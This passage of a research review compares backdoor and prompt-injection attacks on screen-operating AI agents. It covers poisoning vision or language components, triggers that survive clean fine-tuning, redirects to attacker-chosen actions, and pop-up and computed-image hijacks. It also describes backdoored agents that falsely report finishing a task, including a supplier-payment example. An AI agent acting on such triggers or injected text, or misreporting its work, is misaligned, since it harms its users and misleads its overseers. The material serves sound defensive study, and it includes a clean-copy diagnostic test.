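Poisoning only the vision part worked about as well as poisoning the whole model. Poisoning only the language part worked fairly well at first, but fine-tuning on clean phone and web tasks greatly weakened the attack. In the 2B model, its success rate fell from 77.2% on ScreenSpot to between 8.8% and 53.0% on those tasks. The attack remained more successful in the larger model, at between 50.0% and 82.9%.

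Ye and colleagues also tried clean fine-tuning as a defence, by continuing the grounding training on clean examples. Clean data equal to 30% of the original training set cut the success rate of the language-only attack from 80% to 40%. When the vision part contained the poison, even clean data equal to 50% of that set had little effect. A company that downloads a model and trains it thoroughly on clean data could therefore still end up with a working backdoor.

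Backdoors can survive fine-tuning on clean data partly because that data contains no triggers. The loss no longer includes the poisoned term, so no example penalizes the model for going to the patch. The backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights it depends on.

Fine-tuning also changes some weights much more than others. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the vision part of robot models changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements, and that backdoors confined to the stable parts mostly survived. But the language part was also stable, so this difference alone can't explain the gap in the results on screen agents.

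Another possible explanation is that the two parts of the model have access to different information. The vision part of a model like Qwen2-VL processes the screenshot before the text comes in, so it cannot learn the rule "ignore the description". It can instead change the features of the patch so that the language part misidentifies the patch as whatever the description names. The language part then processes this false information normally, and clean fine-tuning improves that processing without weakening the backdoor. When the poison is in the language part, by contrast, the rule has to share weights with the new task. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) shows that this kind of deception is possible in another setting, where a backdoor in the vision part alone made the whole model give coherent but misleading descriptions of triggered pictures.

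Ye and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. They say only that it is intuitive for an attack on visual grounding to work better through the vision part. If the hypothesis is right, the model with a poisoned vision part still processes the description, but every description leads it to the patch. The user could not distinguish this from a model that ignores the text.

The modular test involved no fine-tuning between the poisoning and the test, yet on web tasks the language-only attack on the 2B model succeeded only 37.6% of the time, against 85.5% for the vision-only attack. So the language-only backdoor is weak partly because it transfers poorly to new screens and new phrasing, separately from any effect of clean training.

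Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor might not persist if a developer retrained all of the model's weights. They built the end-to-end agents using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### What counted as a success

In one example from Ye and colleagues, an agent is searching for a MacBook on eBay while a cookie notice is on the screen. Without a trigger, the agent ignores the notice and continues the search. When the trigger is on the notice's "Accept All" button, the agent clicks the button.

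The example makes the redirect easy to imagine, but the harm is slight. Placing the trigger on the consent button also requires an attacker who can alter the page's own buttons. A seller who controls only a product picture could put the trigger there and draw the click to the picture, but not to the consent button.

In the agent tests, Ye and colleagues put the trigger on a randomly chosen clickable element of a recorded screen and checked whether the agent acted at that position. The recording did not respond to the click, so no purchase went through and no data leaked. The agent also had no chance to notice its mistake on the next screen and go back. A success rate of 94% therefore means that the agent acted on the trigger in 94% of single steps, and doesn't directly measure how often an attacker would achieve their goal.

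The agents were also weak by current standards. The fully poisoned 2B agent took the correct action on only 19.2% to 23.9% of clean Mind2Web steps, similar to the unpoisoned one, and was far more reliable at finding the trigger. A more capable agent might be more likely to recover from a stray click, but people would presumably also let it do more unsupervised.

### Newer models

The redirect has worked on some newer models. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues report an attack success rate of 95.3% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 2025 model, compared with 0.7% for an unpoisoned copy. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.0%.

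Kou and colleagues independently reproduced the effect on the same model. They used an icon as the trigger instead of noise, and planted the backdoor while training the model on Android tasks instead of during earlier grounding training. The backdoored agent clicked inside the icon 99.4% of the time and lost no accuracy on clean steps.

The results also explain this agent's lower count of 908 hits in 1,000 in the detection tests. A hit required a click very close to the centre of the icon. Counting any click inside the icon raised the total to 997, so the agent had nearly always found the trigger but sometimes clicked off-centre. It also clicked inside an overlay from a different attack on 89.9% of steps, because the overlay contained the same icon.

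These replications all use one family of models. Kou and colleagues also planted the redirect in OS-Atlas-Base-7B, a model for screen agents, but that too derives from Qwen2-VL. The one test outside the family was on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, where Ye and colleagues got an average success rate of only 60.1%. They attribute this to the model's lack of earlier grounding training and to the short training their resources allowed, which left it able to find the correct element on clean screens only 41.4% of the time.

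A model that locates things poorly is hard to redirect accurately, so progress in visual grounding may well make this attack more reliable. Even so, LLaVA-NeXT and all three Qwen models that Ye and colleagues tested found the trigger more often than they found the elements users might ask for. This would be expected if going to the trigger is easier to learn than following the instruction, but a patch of noise may simply be easier to spot than a button.

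## Redirects to a target the attacker names

In Ye and colleagues' redirect, the agent clicks on the trigger itself, so attackers can draw clicks only to places where they can put a picture. Later attacks let the attacker choose targets away from the trigger, but this usually makes the attack less reliable and sometimes requires much more access.

### Preset actions

The simplest way to separate the two is to link the trigger to an action chosen before training. In *Poison Once, Control Anywhere*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this to models that operate Android phones, with an attack called VIBMA. They defined four behaviours for the triggered agent: it looks up the time, uploads a photo, calls "John Smith" even though the user has written "please do not call anyone", or opens the settings when the user has only asked what is on the screen.

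The agent also writes a short reason for each action, and the attacker chooses that too. A user who reads it may therefore see a plausible reason for the wrong action.

Ye and colleagues had to change the answers in their poisoned examples, while Wang and colleagues changed only the images, and very faintly. Someone checking Wang and colleagues' poisoned data would therefore see only correct answers. They computed the changes so that training on these images moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a triggered screen paired with the attacker's action.

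The attack's success rate depended on the behaviour. Across two datasets and three kinds of trigger, the agent looked up the time in 88.8% to 94.7% of triggered tests, made the phone call in 79.6% to 88.1%, and opened the settings in 72.0% to 83.5%. The harder behaviours also impaired normal use more. The time look-up backdoor lowered accuracy on clean screens by less than five percentage points, but in the worst case the settings backdoor lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 69.0%, a drop that an ordinary test would reveal.

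Each VIBMA dataset trains a model to respond to one trigger with one action by imitating an example that includes one particular request. The phone call shows that the backdoor can override a direct refusal. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how the same backdoor performs on unrelated requests, so it is unclear whether it works regardless of the user's instruction.

Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRAE*, put several triggers into one model. The triggers are ordinary app icons, as they appear in notifications at the top of a phone screen. Each icon makes the agent perform one preset action "irrespective of the task instruction". If δₖ is one of the icons and cₖ is its action, the goal is

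for every I and every X: f(I + δₖ, X) = cₖ

This amounts to several fixed-output backdoors. Even the click always goes to the same point, and the typing action always types the same text. The attacker can choose among them while the agent is running by sending the victim a message through the corresponding app. One icon, for example, makes the agent stop early and report that it completed its task.

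An attacker could also send several notifications in a row to make the agent click, type and then return to the home screen. Luo and colleagues describe such a sequence but tested only single steps on recorded screens. If each step worked 90% of the time and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 73% of the time.

App icons are small and look alike, while the notification frame around them is always the same, so a model can learn to react to the frame and confuse the icons. Luo and colleagues therefore trained their models in two stages. The first stage makes the model's internal features differ more from icon to icon, and the second links each icon to its action. With three icons, the attack succeeded 90.2% to 95.9% of the time on average across four agents, compared with 36.6% to 82.4% for a simpler attack in the style of BadNets.

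Going from three icons to nine lowered the attack's success rate in three of the agents, from 90.2% to 89.3%, from 95.9% to 92.2%, and from 91.9% to 85.1%. In the fourth agent, which supports only seven of the actions, the rate rose to 99.6%. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to that agent's smaller set of actions and more uniform output format.

With the larger set of triggers, accuracy on clean steps also fell by 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points, and harmless notifications set off one of the attacker's actions 11.0% to 25.4% of the time. Phones receive notifications all day, so a user would probably notice something was wrong well before the attacker sent a message.

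### Any object in the picture

A preset list is of limited use on screens the attacker has not seen in advance. In *IAG*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Li and colleagues let the attacker use words to describe any object in a picture. A separate network, the trigger generator, takes the picture and the description and encodes the description as a faint change to the whole picture. The backdoored model then finds the attacker's object, whatever the user asked for. In one screenshot, the user asks for "Back" and the model finds the wishlist icon.

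To state the goal formally, let o be the attacker's description, C_o the position of the object it describes, and δ(I, o) the change that the generator makes to picture I. In the notation used so far, slightly simplified, the attacker wants weights θ that

minimise the average distance between f_θ(I + δ(I, o), X) and C_o

subject to: size of δ(I, o) ≤ ε

and: clean accuracy of f_θ ≈ clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model

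The first line is the attack itself. The second keeps the change too faint for a person to notice, and the third keeps the backdoor hidden in ordinary tests. The desired output C_o depends on the picture and the attacker's description, but not on the user's query X.

On collections of ordinary photographs, the attack's success rate was 45.8% to 71.2% with InternVL-2.5-8B, 39.2% to 63.2% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 29.0% to 53.8% with Ferret-7B. An attack succeeded if the model's box overlapped enough with the box around the attacker's object. Ferret was usually the hardest of the three to control, but it was the easiest on the Flickr30k Entities collection. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 4.2 percentage points.

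The attack succeeded less often on web screens, the case closest to a screen agent, with rates of 32.3% for InternVL, 25.7% for LLaVA and 34.7% for Ferret. These rates are still far better than chance, since a random pick almost never hit the target. But the same backdoored InternVL found the element the user asked for on 75.7% of clean web screens, so the attacker's hidden description worked less than half as often as one typed by the user.

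The model's answers contain both words and coordinates, and both follow the attacker's description. In one example from Li and colleagues, the user asks for the location of a man, and the attacker's description is "woman with her hands on the table". The model replies with "a woman putting her hands on a table" and her position. The changed wording suggests that the model recovered the meaning of the hidden description rather than just learning to output certain coordinates.

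If the attack works perfectly, then

f(I + δ(I, o), X) = f(I, o)

The model follows the attacker's text in the image instead of the user's instruction. Unlike a model that clicks on its trigger, it still matches a description to a location in the image, but the description is the attacker's.

Li and colleagues also tried descriptions of objects that were not in the picture. The models' grounding accuracy then fell by more than 50 percentage points on every dataset tested. Apparently the trigger can override the user's request even when it gives the model no other object to find.

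### Any caption, chosen after training

IAG trains its trigger generator together with the backdoored model, so the attacker has to control the training. Lin and colleagues' attack on image captioning does not require this control. In each poisoned example, they placed a small picture inside the main one and replaced the caption with one describing the small picture. Because the small pictures varied, the model could not fit the data well by memorising a few of them, and it learned the general rule of describing the inset. The attacker can therefore choose a new caption long after training by using an inset the model has never seen.

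A visible inset is easy to spot, and a model without a backdoor may describe it anyway. One such model gave the attacker's caption for 43.3% of pictures with an inset. Lin and colleagues therefore computed two substitutes, a meaningless-looking patch and faint noise, that have nearly the same effect on a vision model as the inset but show nothing recognisable. With these, the model without a backdoor gave the attacker's caption at most 2.0% of the time.

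On new photographs and new captions, the poisoned LLaVA-1.6 gave a caption matching the attacker's 92.0% of the time with a visible inset, 87.7% with the patch and 86.0% with the stronger of two levels of noise. Matches were judged by an automatic measure of similarity, so the attacker controls the meaning but not the exact words. The model gave a matching caption 90.0% of the time when it saw only the inset picture, so the attack with the visible inset worked about as well as the model's captioning allowed.

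In a more realistic test, Lin and colleagues used an image generator to make a picture for each of 200 captions from an existing photo collection. The resulting patches worked 89.2% of the time, and the noise worked 83.7% of the time.

They describe the model as treating the trigger as an instruction. The attacker's choice takes over the output, as in IAG, but the evidence that it replaces the user's instruction is weaker. In captioning, the user always wants a description, and the trigger displaced the content of the picture. If the user asked how many people were in the photo, the model might still answer the question, but count the people in the inset.

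### Why more choice makes the attack less reliable

If a trigger can redirect the agent to any of several targets, it has to encode which one, and the model has to decode that choice as well as detect the trigger. Specifying one of n equally likely targets takes log₂ n bits, which is about 3.2 bits for nine icons and about 10 for 1,000 sentences. A single fixed action takes zero bits, so the model only has to detect the trigger.

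A faint or small trigger can carry less information. When Li and colleagues put more weight on keeping the change invisible, the attack's success rate with InternVL on one photo collection fell from 66.9% to 48.7%. When Lin and colleagues used smaller insets with less detail, the success rate fell from 92.0% to 72.3%.

But the number of choices seems to matter less than whether they appeared in the model's training. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used the IAG method to make LLaVA-1.5-7B answer any question about a picture with one of 1,000 preset sentences. The attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Its success rate on the same model had never exceeded 63.2% with free descriptions of objects in photographs.

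This comparison is not quite fair, because answering with a stored sentence is a different task from finding an object. Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing several attacks on the same captioning task, first with captions from the poisoned training data and then with new ones. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Attack | Captions from training | New captions |
|---|---|---|
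| Fixed list, first method | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Fixed list, second method | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| IAG, adapted to captions | 69.4 | 37.3 |
| IAG, without the limit on visibility | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, visible inset | 97.3 | 92.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, noise | 90.6 | 86.0 |

The comparison may understate IAG, which its designers built for short object descriptions, not whole captions. Still, without the limit on visibility, it works almost perfectly on familiar captions and only half the time on new ones, so most of its failures come from having to generalise. Li and colleagues explain their own results similarly, pointing to the many objects and descriptions the model had not seen in training. They add that a single screen can contain hundreds of possible targets.

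Lin and colleagues' attack lost only about five percentage points on new captions, so letting the attacker choose the target does not always weaken an attack much. A plausible reason is that their trigger imitates a picture, and the model could already describe pictures before the attack. With IAG, the model has to learn a new code that links faint patterns to words. Lin and colleagues still expect the captioning attack to weaken when the insets show things the model cannot describe well.

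### What each attacker needs

The attacks also differ in what the attacker must control, and the ones with the most choice do not always need the most access.

| Attack | Choice while the model is running | Access during training | Access while the model is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBMA (Wang and colleagues) | None | Contributes altered images | Puts the trigger on the screen |
| AgentRAE (Luo and colleagues) | One of up to nine actions | Trains and distributes the model | Sends a notification |
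| IAG (Li and colleagues) | Any object in the picture | Trains and distributes the model | Alters the whole picture |
| Captions (Lin and colleagues) | Any caption | Contributes altered pictures and captions | Puts the trigger in the picture |

An attacker using VIBMA does not need to control the training, but does need a copy of the base model to compute the altered images. Those images normally made up 20% of the training data. Reducing that share to 10% lowered the success rate in the phone-call test from 87.4% to 80.5%, but even 10% is a lot for an outsider to contribute unnoticed.

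AgentRAE is the reverse, because the attacker must get people to use a tampered model but then needs only a victim's contact details and an account on the right messaging app. Luo and colleagues point out that data breaches have exposed many people's phone numbers and email addresses.

IAG requires the attacker to have a lot of control, both when the model is trained and when it is used. Its trigger covers the whole picture and depends on what the picture shows, so a seller who controls only one product photo could not use it. The attacker would need to own the page or be able to alter the screenshot on its way to the model. Even on their own page, they would have to predict fairly exactly what the user's screen would show. The attack also depends on poisoning the model. When Li and colleagues trained only the generator and left InternVL unpoisoned, the attack worked on 8.3% of web screens.

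The captioning attack gives the attacker the widest choice of target and requires only modest access. The attacker contributes training examples but doesn't control the training, computes triggers with a public vision model, and doesn't need to know what else is in the picture. But Lin and colleagues tested the attack on captions, not clicks. The best result among these attacks for a freely described target on a web page is IAG's 34.7% with Ferret.

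## Backdoors that depend on the instruction

A universal redirect sends the click to the same place whatever the user asked for. An attacker can also make the backdoor depend on the request, so that it activates only for certain tasks or does different harm in different tasks. Researchers described such backdoors in agents more than a year before *VisualTrap*.

### Three ways to tamper with one purchase

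Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, studied agents that work with text instead of screenshots. At each step, the agent writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation, such as a page of search results. An attacker has many more places to put a trigger or a harmful action in an agent than in a classifier, because an agent goes through many of these steps while a classifier has one input and one output.

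In their main example, a user wants a pair of size 10 black sneakers for less than $170. An agent without a backdoor searches Amazon and buys a Puma pair, which is the best match. Yang and colleagues compare it with three backdoored agents:

| Agent | Shop | Search | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | Amazon | Black sneakers, size 10, under $170 | Puma, the best match |
| Query attack | Amazon | The same, with "Adidas" added | Adidas |
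| Observation attack | Amazon | The same as with no backdoor | Adidas, if the results include one |
| Thought attack | eBay | The same as with no backdoor | Puma, the best match |

In the query attack, the trigger is the word "sneakers" in the user's request, and the agent looks only for Adidas from the start. In the observation attack, the agent searches normally, and the trigger is an Adidas product in the results. The thought attack changes only the intermediate steps, so the agent uses the shop that the attacker prefers, but the user still gets the right shoes.

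These triggers are ordinary words, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, any customer who asks for sneakers unknowingly sets off the backdoor. In earlier attacks on language models, the attacker usually had to supply the trigger because nobody else knew it.

They tested the query and observation attacks on a small open model, Llama 2 7B. They added at most 50 poisoned examples to its 1,866 training examples, which covered six kinds of agent task and included 351 shopping tasks. The table shows the percentage of 100 sneaker requests on which the agent then followed the attacker's plan.

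| Poisoned examples | Query attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 37 | 17 |
| 10 | 51 | 48 |
| 20 | 73 | 49 |
| 30 | 83 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | 78 |
| 50 | 100 | 78 |

The model learned to react to a word in the request more reliably than to a word in the search results. The agents with the query backdoor also rarely promoted Adidas outside the targeted topic, recommending it at most 1% of the time on 200 shopping requests unrelated to sneakers.

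With 50 poisoned examples, the agent with the query backdoor completed 94% of the sneaker requests, compared with 84% for an agent trained on the same number of extra clean examples. However, its purchases matched the requests less well, with an average score of 48.3 against 61.8 for the clean agent. The scores varied considerably between models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues tested the thought attack on translation instead of shopping. The agent could choose among three translation tools, and the poisoned data taught it to prefer one. It then called that tool more often and completed about as many tasks as before. This is harmful because whoever runs the tool can read the text the agent sends it, even if the agent calls it only once.

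Checking the final answer would not reveal this attack, and checking the agent's written reasoning may not either. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that backdoor attackers can put the harmful action at any intermediate step and pair it with any thought.

BadAgent, another early attack, also used triggers in the user's input and in the environment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a trigger in the input made the agent download a Trojan, while a trigger on a web page made it click a malicious element or buy the attacker's product. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, and generally more than 90% of the time even after further training on clean data. However, the main experiments poisoned half of the training data for each task, far more than an outsider could usually insert.

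### An extra step in a task that still succeeds

Cheng and colleagues brought this design to agents that operate Android phones. Their attack, AgentGhost, sets conditions on both the user's goal and the state of the interaction, which can mean what is on the screen, what the agent has already done, or how far the task has progressed. With a* for the harmful action, the rule is

f(I, T, H) = a* if T meets the goal condition and (I, H) meets the state condition

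f(I, T, H) = the normal action otherwise

For example, if a user asks the agent to install an app and the agent has scrolled earlier in the task, it deletes a folder on the phone before continuing with the installation. In the other two attacks, the agent sends details of the phone to the attacker during a purchase, or opens a malicious website during a search. These attacks add a harmful step to the user's task, whereas a redirected click replaces a step the user needed.

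A backdoor that depends on the request can still be noticeable if it lowers the agent's accuracy on ordinary steps. Cheng and colleagues first tried a simpler attack, triggered by a fixed sentence in the request. It worked almost every time, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary steps fell from 75.8% to 61.1%. With AgentGhost, accuracy on the same steps was 76.4%.

On OS-Atlas-Base-7B, the open model used for the main tests, AgentGhost succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of triggered steps, averaged over the three kinds of harm. Cheng and colleagues report that the backdoor lowered performance in normal use by about 1%. Most of their results fit that figure, but some losses were larger. When the agent received only the overall goal, without step-by-step instructions, it chose the right type of action 82.9% of the time, down from 86.0%.

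The attack was also less consistent on another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, where the agent leaked the phone's details on 73.3% of triggered steps in one test and on at least 99.3% in two others. The attacker also needs considerable control. Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the training or supplies the data, and the attack became much weaker when they poisoned 1% or less of the data.

They scored single steps of recorded tasks, so they inferred that the user's task still succeeds from the accuracy of the remaining steps, not from watching an agent delete a folder and then finish installing the app.

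Cheng and colleagues also designed a defence that trains the agent further on pairs of correct and incorrect actions, so that it learns to prefer the correct ones. After this training, the agent took the exact harmful action on 22.1% of triggered steps, down from 100%, while its accuracy on clean steps fell by about one percentage point. Ordinary training on clean data reduced the rate of harmful actions only to 80.6%.

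The 22.1% understates the remaining risk because it counts only actions that matched the attacker's choice in both type and details. The agent still chose the harmful type of action on 87.5% of triggered steps, so in most cases the defence changed only the details. That is little improvement if, for example, the agent deletes a different folder from the one the attacker chose.

### A harmful action chosen to fit the task

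AgentGhost has a short list of harmful actions, all chosen before training. In *AdapAction*, an attack presented at CVPR in 2026, the backdoored agent itself picks a harmful action that suits the current screen and the user's instruction. Once the backdoor is active,

f(I, T) = h(I, T)

where h is the rule for choosing the harmful action. The right-hand side contains the instruction T, which is missing from the formula for a universal redirect. The user's words still influence what the agent does, but now they also help it to choose the harm.

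The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on the two collections of phone tasks that Cheng and colleagues had used, and the agent still did ordinary tasks well. Actions that fit the task are harder for a reviewing model to flag than fixed actions.

An agent needs to understand its task fairly well to pick a harmful action that fits the task. A more capable agent would therefore probably pick actions that serve the attacker better, much as better visual grounding seems to make a redirect more accurate.

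### What the attacker has to know in advance

An attacker using a universal redirect needs to know where agents will go but not what their users will ask for. For example, a seller who puts a trigger in a product picture can redirect the agent whether the user wants a laptop or a kettle.

With an instruction-dependent backdoor, the attacker has to predict the request, often months before anyone makes it. Requests for sneakers are easy to predict, but covering more requests made the attack less reliable. When Yang and colleagues extended the trigger to shirts, boots and other goods, the query attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68%, and the observation attack's from 78% to 61%. They suspect that clean training examples with similar words, but purchases from other brands, weakened the backdoor.

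In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) made shopping agents buy the most expensive item in the shop. The backdoor needs a rare phrase in the request and then particular pieces of text on the pages that follow, in the right order. Such a narrow backdoor takes a lot of preparation, because the attacker has to explore the shop beforehand to learn which texts appear on the way to that item.

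In return, the attacker gets a great deal of control over when the agents take the harmful action. Across four text models, they took it at least 95% of the time at each of three steps, but at most 4% of the time when part of the chain was missing. However, a redesign of the shop's pages could presumably break the chain, and few customers will type the rare phrase by accident.

An attacker who knows what users will ask for can also do without access to their screens. In the sneaker attack, the customer supplies the trigger, so nobody has to put anything on the screen. The same is true of AgentGhost if its conditions arise in normal use. A universal redirect works on any instruction, but it is useless to an attacker who has no way to get the trigger in front of each victim.

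### How often each backdoor activates

For a backdoor with conditions on both the request and the state, the share of tasks affected is

share of tasks = P(request matches) × P(state matches, given the request) × attack success rate

If 2% of a phone agent's tasks are to install an app and the agent scrolls in half of those tasks, a backdoor that requires both conditions would affect only 1% of all tasks, even if it always worked. If the conditions occur in different steps, the trigger also has to remain in what the agent reads. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that, with a GPT-based agent, triggers persisted in 43.58% of attacks on planning, 60.28% on tools and 77.97% on memory.

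For a universal redirect, the corresponding figure is the share of tasks in which the trigger appears on screen, multiplied by the success rate. This figure does not depend on the user's request, which is the main advantage of the design. But the trigger may appear in only a small share of tasks. A triggered picture on one product page affects only the agents that open a page showing it, while the word "sneakers" affects every sneaker purchase by every user of the poisoned model. So a redirect works on a wider range of tasks but does not necessarily activate more often.

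### Whether the user notices

A redirect leaves the user's step undone. The agent clicks a product picture instead of the search box, and anyone watching can see that something is wrong. Even a user who isn't watching may find that the task took longer or failed.

An agent with an instruction-dependent backdoor can still complete the user's task. In the sneaker example, the shoes arrive, but they aren't the best pair. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, one backdoored agent completed 68% of ordinary shopping tasks, compared with 56% for the same model trained only on clean data. Another model did worse with the backdoor, completing 10% compared with 18%. But some users may choose a backdoored model because it performs well.

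None of these studies tested whether people notice the harm, though some of it would probably be visible. For instance, if a malicious website opens in the phone's browser, a user looking at the phone will see it.

Ordinary trigger words also put the attacker at risk of discovery, because a clean test set may well contain a request for sneakers, while it is very unlikely to contain the attacker's patch of visual noise. A tester who made twenty such requests and got Adidas every time would have good reason to investigate. Adding a condition on the state makes accidental discovery less likely, but the backdoor then activates less often.

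### How precise the harm is

When a backdoor redirects the agent to click on the trigger, the attacker knows where the click will land but not what task it will interrupt. A click on a seller's picture might open the product page during a laptop search but do nothing useful for the attacker during a refund request. Buying the product takes several more steps, and the agent may return to the user's task before completing them.

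An attacker who ties the backdoor to the request can choose a moment when the agent already has what the attack requires. During a purchase, for example, the agent may have a full basket and a saved payment card. Qiu and colleagues used three linked steps to steer the agent to a particular item, which a single misdirected click would be unlikely to do.

### When each design is the more dangerous one

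The universal redirect is most useful to an attacker who knows nothing about the victims. Someone who publishes a popular grounding model can't predict which companies will build agents on it or what their customers will want. A redirect works even for tasks the attacker didn't foresee when poisoning the data. If the attacker can also place pictures on a busy shopping or advertising site, a small gain per click could add up.

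A narrow backdoor can be more dangerous than a universal one when the attacker knows the victim's routine. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers every Friday through the same bank page, and a former employee who knows this can tamper with the model. The backdoor could activate only for payment requests on that page and change the recipient's account number. It would affect only one task a week, but that task transfers money, and the agent would still report that it had made the payment. A universal redirect would be of little use here because the former employee can't put a picture on the bank's page.

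## Overriding the instruction without changing the model

Every attack described so far requires someone to tamper with the model. But an agent can also ignore its user's instruction even if nobody has changed its weights. In both cases, the user asks for a laptop search and sees the agent click something else. The remedy depends on the cause, because replacing a poisoned model removes a universal redirect but doesn't help with a misleading page that would work on the replacement too.

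### Text that the agent takes for an instruction

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a model will read it, and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a seller could write in a laptop's product description that any agent reading it should add the laptop to the basket. The attack doesn't change the model's weights. It works because the model fails to distinguish its user's instructions from text written by someone else.

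The text need not make sense to a person. In *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) computed strings of characters that make a web agent perform one chosen action, such as clicking an advert. The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and read pages as text instead of screenshots. They used 25 instructions to compute one string for each of five websites, then tested each string on 200 instructions. Every string worked at least 83% of the time, so each was close to universal across instructions, without any poisoning.

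The agent was more likely to ignore the strings and obey its user when the instruction had only one obvious action, such as clicking a particular logo. The strings also failed on two other models.

### Pop-ups

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) drew pop-ups on the screens of agents built on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each pop-up showed a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at its position and an "OK" button. The agents clicked the pop-up on 86% of the steps where one appeared. Telling them to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

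An attacker rarely knows the user's request, so Zhang, Yu and Yang also tried other wording. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the agent clicked, with GPT-4-Turbo in the two desktop columns and GPT-4o in the web column.

| What the pop-up said | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, labelled elements | Web, labelled elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
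| Fake virus alert | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| A guess at the request, from the screen | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| Nothing (blank pop-up) | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The agents almost never clicked a blank pop-up, so the attack depended on its words. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *EVA* that the meaning of injected content in general largely determines whether an attack succeeds, while its position, size and colour hardly matter. The trigger in Ye and colleagues' redirect, by contrast, is a patch of meaningless noise that works because the model was trained to respond to it.

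### Images computed to hijack an agent

A picture without readable text can hijack an unpoisoned model too. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) made faint changes to part of a desktop background or to a picture in a social media post. When the agent took a screenshot, the altered picture made it write and run a short program the attacker had chosen, such as one that opens a pornographic website.

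This attack is close to a backdoor turned around. In the notation used earlier, with "loss" for how far the output is from what the attacker wants:

backdoor: choose δ, then find the θ that minimises the average loss of f_θ(I + δ, X)

computed image: leave θ alone, then find the δ that minimises the same average

The backdoor attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, while the other attacker optimizes a picture without changing the model. The backdoor attacker also has to preserve the model's clean accuracy, which the first line leaves out. Averaging over many screens I and instructions X makes both attacks general. When Aichberger and colleagues computed a picture for a single screen and instruction, it failed on every new screen. When they used 12 instructions and 12 screens, it worked every time on new ones with the model's randomness turned off, and 75% to 90% of the time with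 ordinary sampling.

The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights to compute the picture. Aichberger and colleagues computed one picture for three Llama 3.2 models, and it worked on all three but failed on a fourth from the same series.

### What happens when the page changes

In those tests the icons and neighbouring posts varied, but the altered picture stayed in about the same place. A seller can't rely on that, because shopping sites reorder their products all the time. For *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore built simulated versions of six websites where both the picture's position and everything around it changed.

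Pictures made with earlier methods, including that of Aichberger and colleagues, then worked only 4% to 11% of the time on average, depending on the method and the agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues raised this to between 17% and 50% by computing their pictures on many generated pages and drawing the model's attention towards the picture. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent produced exactly the right web address.

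Trained triggers seem to work far better than computed pictures when the page changes. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the improved pictures worked 16.6% of the time, while Ye and colleagues' randomly placed patch worked 94.8% of the time on their poisoned copy of the same model. The comparison is loose, since writing out an exact address is harder than clicking on a patch, and the trained redirect was much weaker on some desktop tasks. I would still expect a large gap, because poisoning adjusts the weights until the model recognises the patch anywhere, while a computed picture has to work with weights that weren't adjusted for it.

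### A screen that changes before the click

An agent acts on a screenshot that is several seconds old. *Zero-Permission Manipulation* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured delays of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds between the screenshot and the tap in six Android agents. If a phone call comes in during that time, a tap meant for the "send" button can answer the call instead.

A malicious app can cause such a change deliberately. Qian and colleagues misdirected single taps in 100% of their tests, using an app with no sensitive permissions. The agent's choice was correct for the screen it had seen, so the fault lies in how the agent and the phone work together. The attack does not require tampering with the model's weights or the image it receives.

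### The clean-copy test

An investigator can distinguish these causes from a backdoor by giving the screenshot, instruction and history from the step that went wrong to both the suspect model and a clean copy, then comparing their responses. The clean copy is the same model without the suspected tampering.

| On the saved screenshot | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|
| Both models go astray | The input |
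| Only the suspect model goes astray | The weights |
| Neither goes astray, but the real click did | The system, for example a screen that changed |

In a live run, a changing screen would also misdirect the clean copy. Replaying the saved screenshot removes the delay, so a tester can distinguish a fault in the system from one in the input.

Suppose that during the laptop search the agent clicks a large banner reading "Continue your laptop search here", and the clean copy clicks it too. The banner has in a sense hijacked the agent, but the click is no evidence of a backdoor. Agents can be diverted this way even without an attacker. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on simulated pages with ordinary distractions. GPT-4o followed the pop-up boxes 6.5% of the time, and CogAgent, a model built for operating screens, followed them 30.6% of the time.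 With rates like these, a single run of each copy proves little. If the suspect clicks the banner 31 times in 100 and the clean copy 29 times, the banner explains the clicks.

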